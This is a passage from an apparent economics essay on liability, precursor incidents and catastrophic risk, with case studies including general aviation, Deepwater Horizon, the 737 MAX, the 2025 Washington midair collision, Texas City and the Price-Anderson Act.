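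The effect of 5 to 9 per cent seems modest compared with the theoretical case of a firm that stops taking care altogether, but *Bestfoods* removed only one possible source of payment. Subsidiaries still had their own assets to lose, and other laws still governed how they handled waste. There might be no such laws to limit the damage from a disaster that no regulator had anticipated.

### When less liability brought fewer accidents

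Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act in 1994 because lawsuits were driving makers of small aircraft out of business. Manufacturers could be sued over aircraft they had built decades earlier, and Cessna and Beech had stopped making small planes. The Act ended most product-liability claims against manufacturers once an aircraft with fewer than 20 seats was 18 years old. Cessna and Beech soon resumed production.

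Accidents then became less common among the exempted aircraft. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) compared aircraft on either side of the age limit, before and after the Act. In a 2013 Marginal Revolution post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, Tabarrok gave the published estimate as 13.6 per cent fewer accidents. Helland and Tabarrok's 2008 working paper had estimated about 11 per cent, or roughly 150 fewer accidents a year.

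Helland and Tabarrok attribute the change to the people who own and fly the planes. A pilot who could sue the manufacturer after a crash bore less of the crash's cost, so losing that right gave the pilot a reason to be more careful. They found that owners retired old planes sooner and flew much less at night, and that pilots of exempt aircraft were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Much of the evidence about these habits came from planes that had crashed, which may not be typical, so Helland and Tabarrok also checked accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather.

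The study measured how owners and pilots responded when an aircraft's maker stopped being liable for it. The maker's own precautions stayed the same, as Helland and Tabarrok intended, because it had fixed the design almost two decades earlier. The result therefore cannot show that liability makes products more dangerous, although it is sometimes taken to, and it leaves open how liability affects the design of a new aircraft. The estimate is also fragile in places. When Helland and Tabarrok compared only 17-year-old and 19-year-old aircraft, they found a similar fall of about 15 per cent, but it was not statistically significant.

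How much this offsets the case for liability depends on what victims can do to protect themselves. A pilot can decide not to fly at night. People living near the example plant can't inspect its valves, and they can move away from the danger only if they know about it, which few will when nothing has gone wrong before. For a disaster that mainly hurts bystanders, reducing the operator's liability would therefore bring few of the benefits that Helland and Tabarrok found.

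### Why accident counts cannot settle the question

The studies of firms give good reason to think that firms respond to how much they can lose, but they do not measure how firms respond to an event that has never happened. Even the Texas blowouts were frequent enough to count, since there was roughly one for every twelve years that a rig worked and there were hundreds of rigs.

Suppose a new law cut the yearly risk at 100 plants like the example plant from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. An economist comparing the ten years before the law with the ten years after would expect one disaster in the first period and 0.1 in the second. Even the first period would have a 37 per cent chance of no disaster. Like the firms, the economist would have too few accidents to learn from, and could easily find no difference even though the law had removed 90 per cent of the risk.

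Researchers can instead count precautions, as Akey and Appel did with pollution control. This works when they already know which precautions matter. More safety spending at the example plant would be encouraging, but it would not show that the plant had become safer if nobody understood how the plant might fail.

The shortfall can also be much larger in a catastrophe. A Texas driller might face a plugging bill of $100,000 with $80,000 in assets, and a bond can cover the difference. If a disaster would cost ten times a firm's assets, even doubling those assets leaves most of the harm unpaid. In the worked example, a firm whose assets rose from $50 billion to $100 billion would still spend nothing on care. The studies therefore support the direction the theory predicts better than they support any particular estimate of how a firm would behave at that scale.

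### Tanker spills after *Exxon Valdez*

Oil spills are a closer case because the largest can cost far more than an ordinary operator owns. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil, Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which makes shipowners liable for removal costs and damages (Jin and Kite-Powell, 1999). Jin and Kite-Powell note that one large spill in a sensitive area can do billions of dollars of damage, and that independent foreign tankers carried 70 per cent of American oil imports. Such tankers often belong to companies with few other assets.

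The Act raised the limit on a tanker owner's liability from $150 to $1,200 per gross ton. For a tanker of 100,000 gross tons, the limit rose from $15 million to $120 million, still a small part of the cost of a multibillion-dollar spill. The owner also had to show in advance that it could pay up to the limit. The limit did not apply if gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of federal safety rules caused the spill, and states could impose further liability.

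Tankers spilled much less oil in American waters after the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from liability. The Act also required new tankers to have double hulls and phased out single-hulled ones. A double hull can keep the cargo in after a grounding whether or not the owner fears being sued. Spills were also falling in the rest of the world, and the decline began before the Act. ITOPF, which advises on spills from ships, counted about 25 large tanker spills a year worldwide in the 1970s and about nine a year in the 1980s.

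Shipowners had also just seen a major tanker disaster and watched Exxon pay for it. Some of their extra care may have come from the Exxon Valdez spill itself, which made an unlikely loss vivid, regardless of the liability limit Congress then set. Industries that have already had a catastrophe may become more careful for the same reason, but this effect does little to prevent an industry's first catastrophe.

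### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. BP held the lease and directed the work, and its contractor Transocean owned and ran the rig.

The Oil Pollution Act capped a firm's liability for damages from an offshore well at $75 million, but also made it liable for the full cost of removing the oil. BP said it would not rely on the cap, and by 2018 it put its total bill at about $65 billion. That total includes clean-up and fines, which the cap did not cover, and a settlement of about $20 billion with the federal government and five states.

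The $75 million cap cannot by itself explain why BP took too little care. As with tankers, the cap did not protect a grossly negligent operator, and in 2014 a federal judge found that BP had been grossly negligent. A well-advised BP manager in 2009 would have known that a reckless decision could cost the company far more than $75 million. BP also had enough money to pay for the disaster and survive. The explanation therefore has to include what BP and Transocean believed about the risk, or how they treated the people who managed it, as well as how much they could lose.

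BP and Transocean took false comfort from the Deepwater Horizon's good injury record. The rig had gone seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work, and executives from both companies were visiting on the day of the explosion, partly to congratulate the crew. Transocean later called 2010, the year of the explosion, its best year for safety and paid its executives bonuses on that basis. It later apologised for the wording.

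Earlier incidents at wells were better warnings. On 8 March, six weeks before the disaster, oil or gas entered the Macondo well, and the crew did not notice for about half an hour. The pipe became stuck, and BP had to abandon that section and drill around it. An even closer precursor occurred on 23 December 2009 on another Transocean rig, in the North Sea. That crew was replacing heavy drilling mud with seawater after a pressure test had apparently shown that the well was sealed, much as the Deepwater Horizon crew would do in April. Oil and gas came up the well, but the crew shut it in time. The presidential commission on the disaster found in *Deep Water* (2011) that Transocean had written up the lessons but never got them to the Deepwater Horizon crew.

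Transocean had recognised the importance of the North Sea event while there was still time to act. Yet the event had injured nobody, so it produced no tort claim and no punitive damages. BP is a clear example of a company that did not take enough care, even though it had the assets to pay and its industry had useful precursors. But this is only one accident, and even a very careful driller might have had bad luck.

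### A tax for the part nobody can pay

After the Deepwater Horizon spill, the economists Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser (2011), in *Deterring and Compensating Oil-Spill Catastrophes*, proposed two-tier liability for deep-sea drilling and other catastrophic risks. A company would be strictly liable for harm up to the value of its own resources and insurance. It would also pay an annual tax equal to the harm it is expected to cause beyond that amount in the coming year.

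At the example plant, a firm with $100 billion would be liable for the first $100 billion of a trillion-dollar disaster. Without precautions, its tax would be 0.1 per cent of the remaining $900 billion, or $900 million a year. The best precautions would cut the tax to $90 million. Because the tax and the firm's expected liability would together equal the whole expected harm, the firm would spend the ideal $230 million on care. The tax covers only the damage the firm could not pay for, so the firm doesn't pay twice for the same damage.

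This tax solves the problem of limited assets without waiting for a smaller accident to hurt somebody, but it has to fall when the firm becomes safer. If the government charged every plant the same $900 million, the firm could not lower its tax by taking care. It would again spend nothing on precautions, although the tax might lead it to close a plant that wasn't worth running.

The government also needs a reasonable estimate of the risk. Suppose officials rewarded precautions in the correct proportion but thought every plant was ten times safer than it was. The firm would spend about $64 million on care instead of $230 million. It would spend nothing under liability alone, so even a poor estimate can be useful.

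Officials could improve the estimate for a deepwater well by studying events like the one in the North Sea, but a tax that rose after each report would give companies a reason to hide such events. An independent inspector or a penalty for hiding them could weaken that incentive.

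## Whether small incidents foretell large ones in aviation and process plants

Commercial aviation has gone further than most industries in persuading people to report events like the one in the North Sea, largely by promising not to punish those who do. With tens of thousands of flights a day, it also has many such events to report. If precursors can make up for weak liability in any industry, they should in aviation. But precursors help only if they occur, share their causes with the disasters, and lead somebody to act.

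### How aviation learns from incidents

In 1929 there were 51 fatal airline accidents, about one for every million miles flown. The sociologist John Downer, who gives these figures in a review for LSE's business blog, calculates that the same rate today would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year. Large commercial jets had 16 fatal accidents in over 65 million hours of flight in 2013, or about one for every four million hours, according to Carl Macrae's article in LSE's magazine *risk&regulation*.

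Much of this improvement began with crash investigations. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) works out why and recommends changes. It cannot impose them, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can order owners to inspect or modify a type of aircraft, or write a rule that applies across types. Soon after TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in 1974, the FAA required large airliners to carry an instrument that warns the crew when the ground is too close. A damages claim would have given TWA a reason to change its own aircraft, whereas the rule also covered its competitors.

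Operators must also notify the NTSB of some serious incidents that are not accidents, such as a fire in flight, and controllers must report certain events in the airspace they manage. These duties work best when an event leaves evidence or has a witness. A pilot who misreads an altitude and quickly corrects the mistake may be the only person who knows about it.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to learn about such mistakes. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA analysts remove the names from each report, look for hazards and alert whoever can fix them. Houston, McClure and Crowe quote one report sent to federal officials, in which a co-pilot bound for San Diego described how the captain pulled up sharply to avoid a Navy jet at 10,800 feet.

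Airlines run similar programmes of their own, and a medium or large airline may receive tens of thousands of reports a year. Most concern small matters such as a lost tool or a wrong entry in a flight computer. Macrae studied the investigators who read these reports and found them deeply sceptical of the usual scores for severity and likelihood. They looked instead for signs that the airline understood or controlled some part of its operations less well than it had assumed. But they can only judge incidents that are reported, and Downer points out that a controller who almost confuses two call signs may come close to disaster without noticing.

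### Which near misses airlines learn from

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, tested whether airlines become safer after events that hurt nobody. They examined safety data for 64 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 (*Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says*, 2016). Dillon and Tinsley had already found in the laboratory that people often relax after a near miss.

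They used fixed-effects Poisson regressions. A Poisson regression suits events that are few enough to count, such as an airline's accidents in a year. In simplified form, the model is

log(μ) = a + b × n

where μ is the number of bad events one would expect at an airline in a given period, and n is the number of earlier events from which it could have learned. The fixed effects give each airline its own value of a, so the model compares an airline with itself at other times instead of with a larger or better-run competitor. A negative b means that bad events become rarer as experience grows. If b were −0.05, for example, each additional earlier event would go with about 5 per cent fewer bad events later.

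Airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. In Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, Madsen explains that airlines learned from a near miss when it belonged to a recognised category that was known to have caused accidents, such as fires on board or ice on the wings. Airlines paid less attention to faulty cockpit displays, false alarms, crew members falling ill, and aircraft rolling on the runway when they should have stopped.

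This suggests that airlines start to take a type of near miss seriously only after they learn from an accident what it can lead to, so near misses may not prevent the first disaster of a given kind.

Part of the result could have more innocent explanations. Some of the neglected events may be harmless, in which case studying them closely would not have reduced accidents. Some of the improvement after an airline's own accidents may also be due to chance, since an airline that has had an unusually bad year will probably do better the next year whether or not it learns anything. But chance of this kind does not explain why airlines improved after accidents at other companies.

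Madsen and colleagues also illustrate how hard near misses can be to interpret. They cite a month of monitoring at four airports, during which no two aircraft collided on a taxiway but some came within three seconds of a possible collision.

| Airport | Aircraft interactions | Within three seconds of collision | Rate per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 253,360 | 21 | 8 |
| New York (Kennedy) | 148,883 | 8 | 5 |
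| Minneapolis-St Paul | 64,607 | 6 | 9 |
| Memphis | 16,433 | 5 | 30 |

Of the four airports, Atlanta had the most close encounters between aircraft and Memphis had the highest rate. This might mean that one of them is the most dangerous of the four, or that its staff are especially good at handling aircraft close together. Telling which would require knowing the proportion of encounters that end in a collision, which nobody could measure because there were no collisions.

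Sometimes an accident shows that earlier risky flights were a warning. Pilots landing at Burbank, California, had flown a steep, fast approach known as a "slam dunk" without crashing. On 5 March 2000, the crew of Southwest Flight 1455 flew one to a short runway. Their Boeing 737 broke through a metal fence at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station.

### A crash that did not prevent the next one

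Airlines learn more from accidents than from near misses, but they can learn too late to prevent another crash, even when investigators find the cause quickly. On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea. A faulty sensor had triggered a flight-control program called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. On 10 March 2019, the same program contributed to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Boeing reaches settlement of US case on 737 MAX crash* (2026).

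The first crash had its own precursor. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew, helped by another pilot riding in the cockpit, switched off the motor that MCAS was using to move the tail and landed safely. But their written report left out the most alarming symptoms and how they had dealt with them, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew had complete information.

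After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault while Boeing worked on new software. The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to keep flying even after its analysts estimated, in December 2018, that without a correction the fault could cause about 15 crashes over the fleet's life of roughly 45 years. If those crashes were spread evenly, there would have been an 11 per cent chance of one in the 132 days between the two accidents. The estimate for those months would have been lower, because few of the aircraft were in service yet.

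Boeing could afford the damages. In November 2025 a jury in Chicago awarded $28.45 million to the family of one victim of the Ethiopian crash, and in August 2026 another family won $29 million, as reported in Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. If the family of every victim received $28.45 million, Boeing would owe $9.8 billion, less than a tenth of its 2018 revenue. The November verdict came more than six years after the crash, too late for Boeing to learn anything about MCAS from the award. But the company could foresee such claims from the day of the first accident, and it still kept its aircraft in the air. The problem was more likely that Boeing and the FAA misjudged the risk and how well pilots would cope with it.

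### The Washington midair collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac River that passed under the approach to one of the runways. The route's maximum altitude was 200 feet, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet. If the helicopter had kept to the riverbank at 200 feet, it would have passed about 75 feet below a normally descending jet.

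Investigators found many precursors to the DCA midair collision in several separate sources of data, as NTSB chairwoman Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

| What was counted near the airport | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes that airline pilots reported | About 18 a year |
| Cockpit alarms instructing a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft | About 15 a month |
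| Helicopters on Routes 1 or 4 within 500 feet of an aeroplane | 5.6 a month |
| Helicopters on Routes 1 or 4 within 1,000 feet of an aeroplane | 65.6 a month |
| Helicopters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically of an aeroplane | 390 a month |

In the weeks after the midair collision between PAT25 and Flight 5342, FlightGlobal reported that there had been 15,214 "close-proximity events" between October 2021 and December 2024. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) reports that 49 per cent of helicopters on Route 4 exceeded the altitude limits at least once.

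After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, controllers at the airport proposed moving or abolishing that part of Route 4, and they repeated the proposal in later years. Members of the group recalled that senior FAA managers gave them little explanation for not adopting it. The controllers also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The agency refused because it uses that term for places on the ground.

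Other warnings went unrecognised or were not passed on. An automatic FAA programme produced 874 preliminary reports about the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers looked mainly for broken rules and classified none of the reports as a near midair collision. The Army had no programme for analysing its helicopters' flight data, and its safety records contained no near misses around Washington. Many helicopter operators did not know that they were setting off alarms in airliners. One operator changed its procedures when it found out, which suggests that just passing on the information could have helped.

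The risk would still have been hard to infer from the number of encounters alone. If each of the 15,214 events had a 1 in 20,000 chance of becoming a collision, there would be a collision about every four years on average, but still a 47 per cent chance of none in the whole period. An official who saw thousands of encounters end safely could reasonably conclude that most were harmless, but not that the airspace was safe. The map was better evidence, because a planned gap of 75 feet leaves little room for a pilot to drift or an altimeter to be slightly wrong, and anyone could have seen this before a collision happened.

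#### After the collision

The FAA removed the dangerous part of Route 4 from its charts within two months. In January 2026 the NTSB approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations (*Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026), and the final report followed in February. The probable cause, quoted in FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*, begins with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, and includes the agency's failure to review the route and act on recommendations. In October 2026 an Army report also found a series of systemic failures, according to Bash's *New Army report reveals systemic failures leading to deadly DCA mid-air collision* (2026).

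The rest of the response has been slower. Controllers are no longer allowed to rely only on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. But in September, *Families of the 67 who died in last year's midair collision* (Funk, 2026) reported that the NTSB was still dissatisfied with the FAA's response to a third of the 33 recommendations it had received. On 17 November, two leading senators announced a congressional agreement to require equipment that shows civilian pilots where nearby aircraft are. *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, in The Straits Times, notes that the NTSB had recommended such equipment for decades. Congress still had to settle the rules for military aircraft.

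#### The claims for damages

The thousands of close encounters injured nobody, so they became legally important only after the collision killed 67 people. The first complaint, filed by Clifford Law Offices (2025), alleges that American Airlines, its subsidiary PSA and the federal government knew or should have known of the danger. Wisner Baum, another firm representing families, describes in *One Year After DCA Midair Disaster, Families Fight for Accountability* (2026) a claim that the Army failed to analyse and respond to repeated close encounters.

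In December 2025 the government admitted that it had breached its duty of care and caused the accident (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *US Admits Liability in Chopper-Jet Crash Over Potomac River*). By then there were about two dozen lawsuits. American and PSA asked the court to dismiss the claims against them, arguing that the families should pursue the government because nobody could show that American had violated a federal standard (Legal Newsline, *Judge on D.C. mid-air crash cases tells lawyers to shut up*). In August 2026 the two airlines settled their claims to make the government share or cover any damages (Chiem, 2026, *Feds Settle American Airlines Claims Over DC Midair Collision*). The judge had set the trial for April 2027 (Ryan, 2025, *Judge Sets 2027 Trial in Fatal D.C. Midair Collision Case*).

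The federal government can pay damages, but the money generally comes from a central Treasury fund, so an FAA manager who declines to move a helicopter route does not put the agency's budget at risk. The statute that allows such suits also rules out punitive damages. Weil's proposal would therefore not have applied to the FAA or the Army, even if one of the earlier encounters had injured somebody, though it might have applied to an airline.

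### Liability and the willingness to report

A pilot who reports a mistake supplies evidence against himself, so the Aviation Safety Reporting System hides reporters' names and limits the penalties they face. The FAA will not normally fine a pilot or suspend his licence for an accidental violation if he reported it within ten days and has had a clean record for the past five years. This protection excludes accidents and crimes, and it does not cover damages, so an injured passenger could still sue the pilot.

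Denmark's experience suggests that such promises matter a great deal. A 2001 law made aviation reports confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment. Danish air traffic controllers had been filing about 15 reports a year. In the first year under the new law they filed more than 900, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a handbook by an international group of aviation safety specialists. Incidents almost certainly did not become sixty times as common, so controllers had probably been leaving most of them unreported.

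The evidence from the Washington investigation is similar. Some FAA staff told investigators they feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one specialist would not speak until she had retired. Yet controllers at the airport said they were comfortable using their confidential reporting programme, which received 520 reports about the airport between January 2011 and August 2023.

There is much less evidence that fear of civil lawsuits suppresses reports than that fear of discipline, losing a licence or prosecution does. Claimants usually sue the employer, so employees seldom pay damages themselves. Fear of a lawsuit is therefore more likely to affect whether a company sets up a reporting programme and how widely it shares what it learns. The National Academy of Engineering committee raised the concern about lawsuits but did not measure how many incidents go unreported.

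American courts have disagreed about whether companies can withhold internal safety reports from people who sue them. After an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a federal court gave limited protection to reports that pilots had made to the airline's safety programme. After a Comair jet crashed in Kentucky in 2006, another federal court refused to protect such reports. Airlines kept adopting these programmes despite the uncertainty, which suggests that fear of lawsuits was not strong enough to stop them. Congress has barred claimants from using the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages, although they can use many of the facts that its investigators collect.

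A company's incentive to keep records of warnings depends on how much they help it prevent disasters. Suppose a disaster would cost it $10 billion in damages, or $11 billion if its records showed that it had been warned. Keeping the records lowers its expected damages if they help to prevent more than about 9 per cent of such disasters. A firm with only $10 billion has less to lose by keeping them than a richer one, because it could not pay the extra $1 billion.

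### Downer's argument about jetliners

Other industries have tried to copy aviation's reporting systems, but reporting may be only a small part of why flying is safe. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer argues that airliners became extremely reliable because manufacturers changed their designs slowly, airlines flew the planes in huge numbers for decades, and investigators corrected the mistakes that each failure revealed. Most other technologies that could cause a catastrophe will never have that much operating experience.

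Regulators want the most critical aircraft systems to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion hours of flight. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take 114 years to complete a billion hours. They would have to fly for about 340 years without a single such failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a system met the target. Manufacturers therefore rely on shorter tests and on calculations, both of which depend on assumptions about how the system might fail.

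Reasonable engineering assumptions can still be wrong. On 28 April 1988, part of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 above Hawaii, and a flight attendant was swept out. Engineers had expected a crack in the fuselage to open a small flap that would release the cabin pressure safely. They had not allowed for many tiny cracks joining up in an old aircraft that had made an exceptional number of short flights. Downer calls an event like this a rational accident, because competent people following good methods could have failed to foresee it. After the accident, airlines and regulators knew what to look for in ageing aircraft.

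On this account, aviation became reliable by learning from many crashes, each of them terrible but limited. An industry whose first serious failure could devastate a region cannot learn in the same way. It may also have only a few dozen installations, built to different designs, so even a long record at one is weak evidence about the others. Engineers can still calculate that such a plant is as reliable as an airliner, but they have no comparable experience against which to check their assumptions.

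One reply is that engineers do not have to test a whole plant, because valves, pumps and sensors fail often enough to measure and a designer can combine their failure rates. If three independent safeguards each fail once in 1,000 demands, all three will fail together only once in a billion. This calculation works only if the safeguards are independent. If a flood or a faulty design disables all three once in 100,000 demands, total failure is about 10,000 times as likely as the calculation suggests. Component tests rarely reveal such a shared cause, which is why Downer gives so much weight to failures in service.

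New airliners are a better objection. The Airbus A380 was by far the largest airliner ever built when it entered service in 2007, and it has never had a fatal accident, so its designers must have been able to apply what they had learned from other aircraft. Downer could answer that most of its features came from designs that had already flown millions of hours. The 737 MAX fits this answer, but it also shows that people who rely on inherited experience need to know which changes make it irrelevant. It was a revision of a familiar aircraft, and its most dangerous new feature was a piece of software that seemed minor at the time.

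An industry might also learn from near misses, without suffering the accidents. Downer accepts much of this in his review of Macrae, where he says that near misses become valuable once accidents are too rare to learn enough from. But people can learn from near misses only if they recognise them, and the results of Madsen and colleagues suggest that aviation's skill at interpreting them may depend on its history of crashes. Downer's argument therefore seems to me too pessimistic about technologies with many observable failures, but largely right about those with almost none.

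### Heinrich's ratio

Factories and process plants have relied on a much older and simpler idea about small accidents. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 a minor injury and one a major injury. Safety managers often draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. In 1969 Frank Bird, who also worked in insurance, drew a similar triangle from about 1.7 million accidents reported by 297 companies.

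If the ratio of minor to serious accidents stays the same, a company that reduces its minor accidents will also have fewer serious ones, and it can check its progress every month without waiting for a death. But a stable ratio does not show that small accidents cause large ones, or that both have the same causes. Even where the ratio holds on average, a company can change it by preventing only the minor accidents.

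Critics have also questioned Heinrich's numbers. In *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011), the safety consultant Fred Manuele reported that Heinrich's original records were not available to check, and that his description of what he had counted changed between editions. Later editions applied the ratio to accidents "of the same kind and involving the same person". This condition matters because the proportion of accidents that cause serious injury varies enormously with the hazard. A fall from a tall roof, for example, is far more likely to cause serious injury than a trip over a hose.

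Many managers dropped the condition and applied the triangle to a whole site. Suppose a refinery has 100 injuries a year, 98 from falls, cuts and strains and two from leaks of flammable liquid. A safety campaign halves the first group to 49, while poor maintenance doubles the injuries from leaks to four. The total falls to 53, and the managers can report a 47 per cent improvement although the danger of an explosion may have doubled.

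### The Texas City refinery

BP's Texas City refinery came close to this example. In 2004 it recorded the lowest injury rate in its history, although three major incidents killed three people there that year. In March 2005 an explosion killed 15 more while workers were restarting a tower used to separate the ingredients of petrol.

The Chemical Safety Board found that the operators pumped liquid into the tower for hours without letting any out. The level gauge worked only near the bottom of the tower, and it wrongly showed the liquid falling. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound. The liquid overflowed into a vent stack and shot out of the top. The stack had no flare to burn it off, so a cloud of vapour spread across the ground until something, probably an idling truck, ignited it. Everyone who died was in or near temporary offices that BP had placed close to the stack.

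These causes had already produced smaller events. Eight serious releases of flammable material had come from the same stack in earlier years, and the liquid had risen too high in the tower during most of its previous start-ups. BP did not investigate these events. Operators had evidently come to see a high level as a normal part of starting the unit, much as shuttle engineers came to see foam strikes as normal. The earlier events were useful precursors, but the refinery's managers were watching the injury rate instead.

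Liability did little to draw BP managers' attention to vapour releases at the Texas City refinery. A worker who breaks an arm can claim compensation, so injuries appear in a company's accounts as well as its safety statistics, but a vapour cloud that drifts away harmlessly costs only the lost product. BP set aside about $1.6 billion for claims after the 2005 explosion, and could afford it, but the earlier releases that would have justified buying a flare had cost it almost nothing. Five years later, managers on the Deepwater Horizon again took comfort from a good injury record.

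The industry has since tried to count more relevant events. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard that sorts incidents at refineries and chemical plants into four tiers. The first tier covers large leaks of dangerous material, and the second covers smaller leaks. The third covers demands on safety systems, such as a relief valve opening, and the fourth covers lapses in routine work, such as overdue inspections. Under this scheme, the releases from the stack and the high levels in the tower would both have counted as incidents even if no one was hurt.

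A single plant will still learn slowly from its worst leaks. If it averages two a year, it will have one or none in 41 per cent of years by chance, so one good year is weak evidence that the plant has become safer. The lower tiers contain far more events, and companies can pool their figures. But a plant might open its relief valves more often because its processes are unstable, or because its operators now use the valves as they should, and someone who understands the plant has to find out which.

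## Liability and missed precursors in nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ranks precursors by their probability of core damage, which is a finer scale than the petroleum industry's four tiers. American reactor owners are also subject to a liability law that Congress wrote for accidents too large for any one company to pay for. The industry has therefore tried to address both the lack of money to pay for such accidents and the lack of knowledge about them.

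### The Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, utilities and reactor makers wanted a limit on their liability before they would build commercial plants. Congress gave them one in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how compensation would be funded after an accident today.

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can pay |
|---|---|---|
| First | The site's private insurers | $500 million |
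| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, in equal shares | $15 billion |
| Surcharge of 5 per cent on the second layer | The same owners | $750 million |
| Anything more | Congress decides | No fixed sum |

The first layer is liability insurance that the owner must buy before any accident. The owner must carry as much as private insurers will sell, which rose from $450 million to $500 million in January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that a site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for this cover.

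Owners pay for the second layer only after an accident that does more than $500 million of harm. Each then owes up to $158 million per reactor, or about $166 million with the surcharge, even if its own reactors are hundreds of miles away and perfectly run. An owner pays at most $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. The first $500 million, the owners' payments and the surcharge total about $16.3 billion. Above that the industry owes nothing, and the Act does not specify where any further money would come from.

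The reactor's owner takes on all liability to the public, including for mistakes by the company that designed the reactor. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences, which makes its liability close to strict. In 2024 Congress extended the commission's authority to cover new reactors by forty years, to the end of 2065.

No accident has yet led to claims beyond the first layer of insurance. The most expensive was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers had $140 million available and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

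### Why reactor owners watch one another

If an accident exhausts the fund, the damaged plant's insurers pay the first $500 million, and its owner then owes the same $166 million per reactor as every other owner. The owner of a single reactor therefore loses no more to public claims from its own accident than from someone else's.

If each reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an accident every year, this owner would expect to pay about $1,700 a year for accidents at its own reactor and about $156,000 a year for accidents at the other 94. It therefore has far more to gain from making the other reactors safer than its own. But $156,000 is a small sum for a nuclear plant, so the pool gives owners only a modest reason to spend money monitoring one another.

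A frightened government might close every reactor after an accident, which gives reactor owners a stronger reason to care about safety at other plants than the payments they could owe to the liability pool. A plant that generates 1,000 megawatts and sells its power at $40 a megawatt-hour earns roughly $315 million a year. If an accident elsewhere led the government to close every reactor for a year, the plant's owner would lose about twice the largest payment it could owe to the pool.

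American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's account of INPO, takes its title from the owners' belief that the worst-run plant could ruin them all. INPO sends teams of engineers, some borrowed from other utilities, to inspect and grade each plant every couple of years. Its reports are confidential, but chief executives learn at their meetings how their plants compare. INPO also studies failures at one plant and tells the others what to check, a service that airlines lacked before TWA Flight 514.

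Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the strength and weakness of this arrangement. INPO criticised the plant's management for years, but little changed. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its senior managers, and the company's leaders soon left. Pressure from other owners evidently mattered, but it worked much better once the regulator had closed the plant.

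New reactors below 100 megawatts would stay outside the pool because they need only the first layer of insurance. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors that would share one policy of at most $74 million. Its owner would owe nothing after an accident elsewhere, so it would lack even the modest financial reason that pool members have to watch other plants.

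### What the cap is worth to an owner

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because owners don't have to insure against the harm above it. The value of the subsidy per reactor is

s = p × m

where p is the yearly chance of an accident that does more harm than the cap, and m is the average amount by which the harm would exceed it.

Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell (1990) estimated that the liability cap Congress set in 1988 subsidized each reactor by about $22 million a year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected the calculation and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at about $600,000, less than 1 per cent of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

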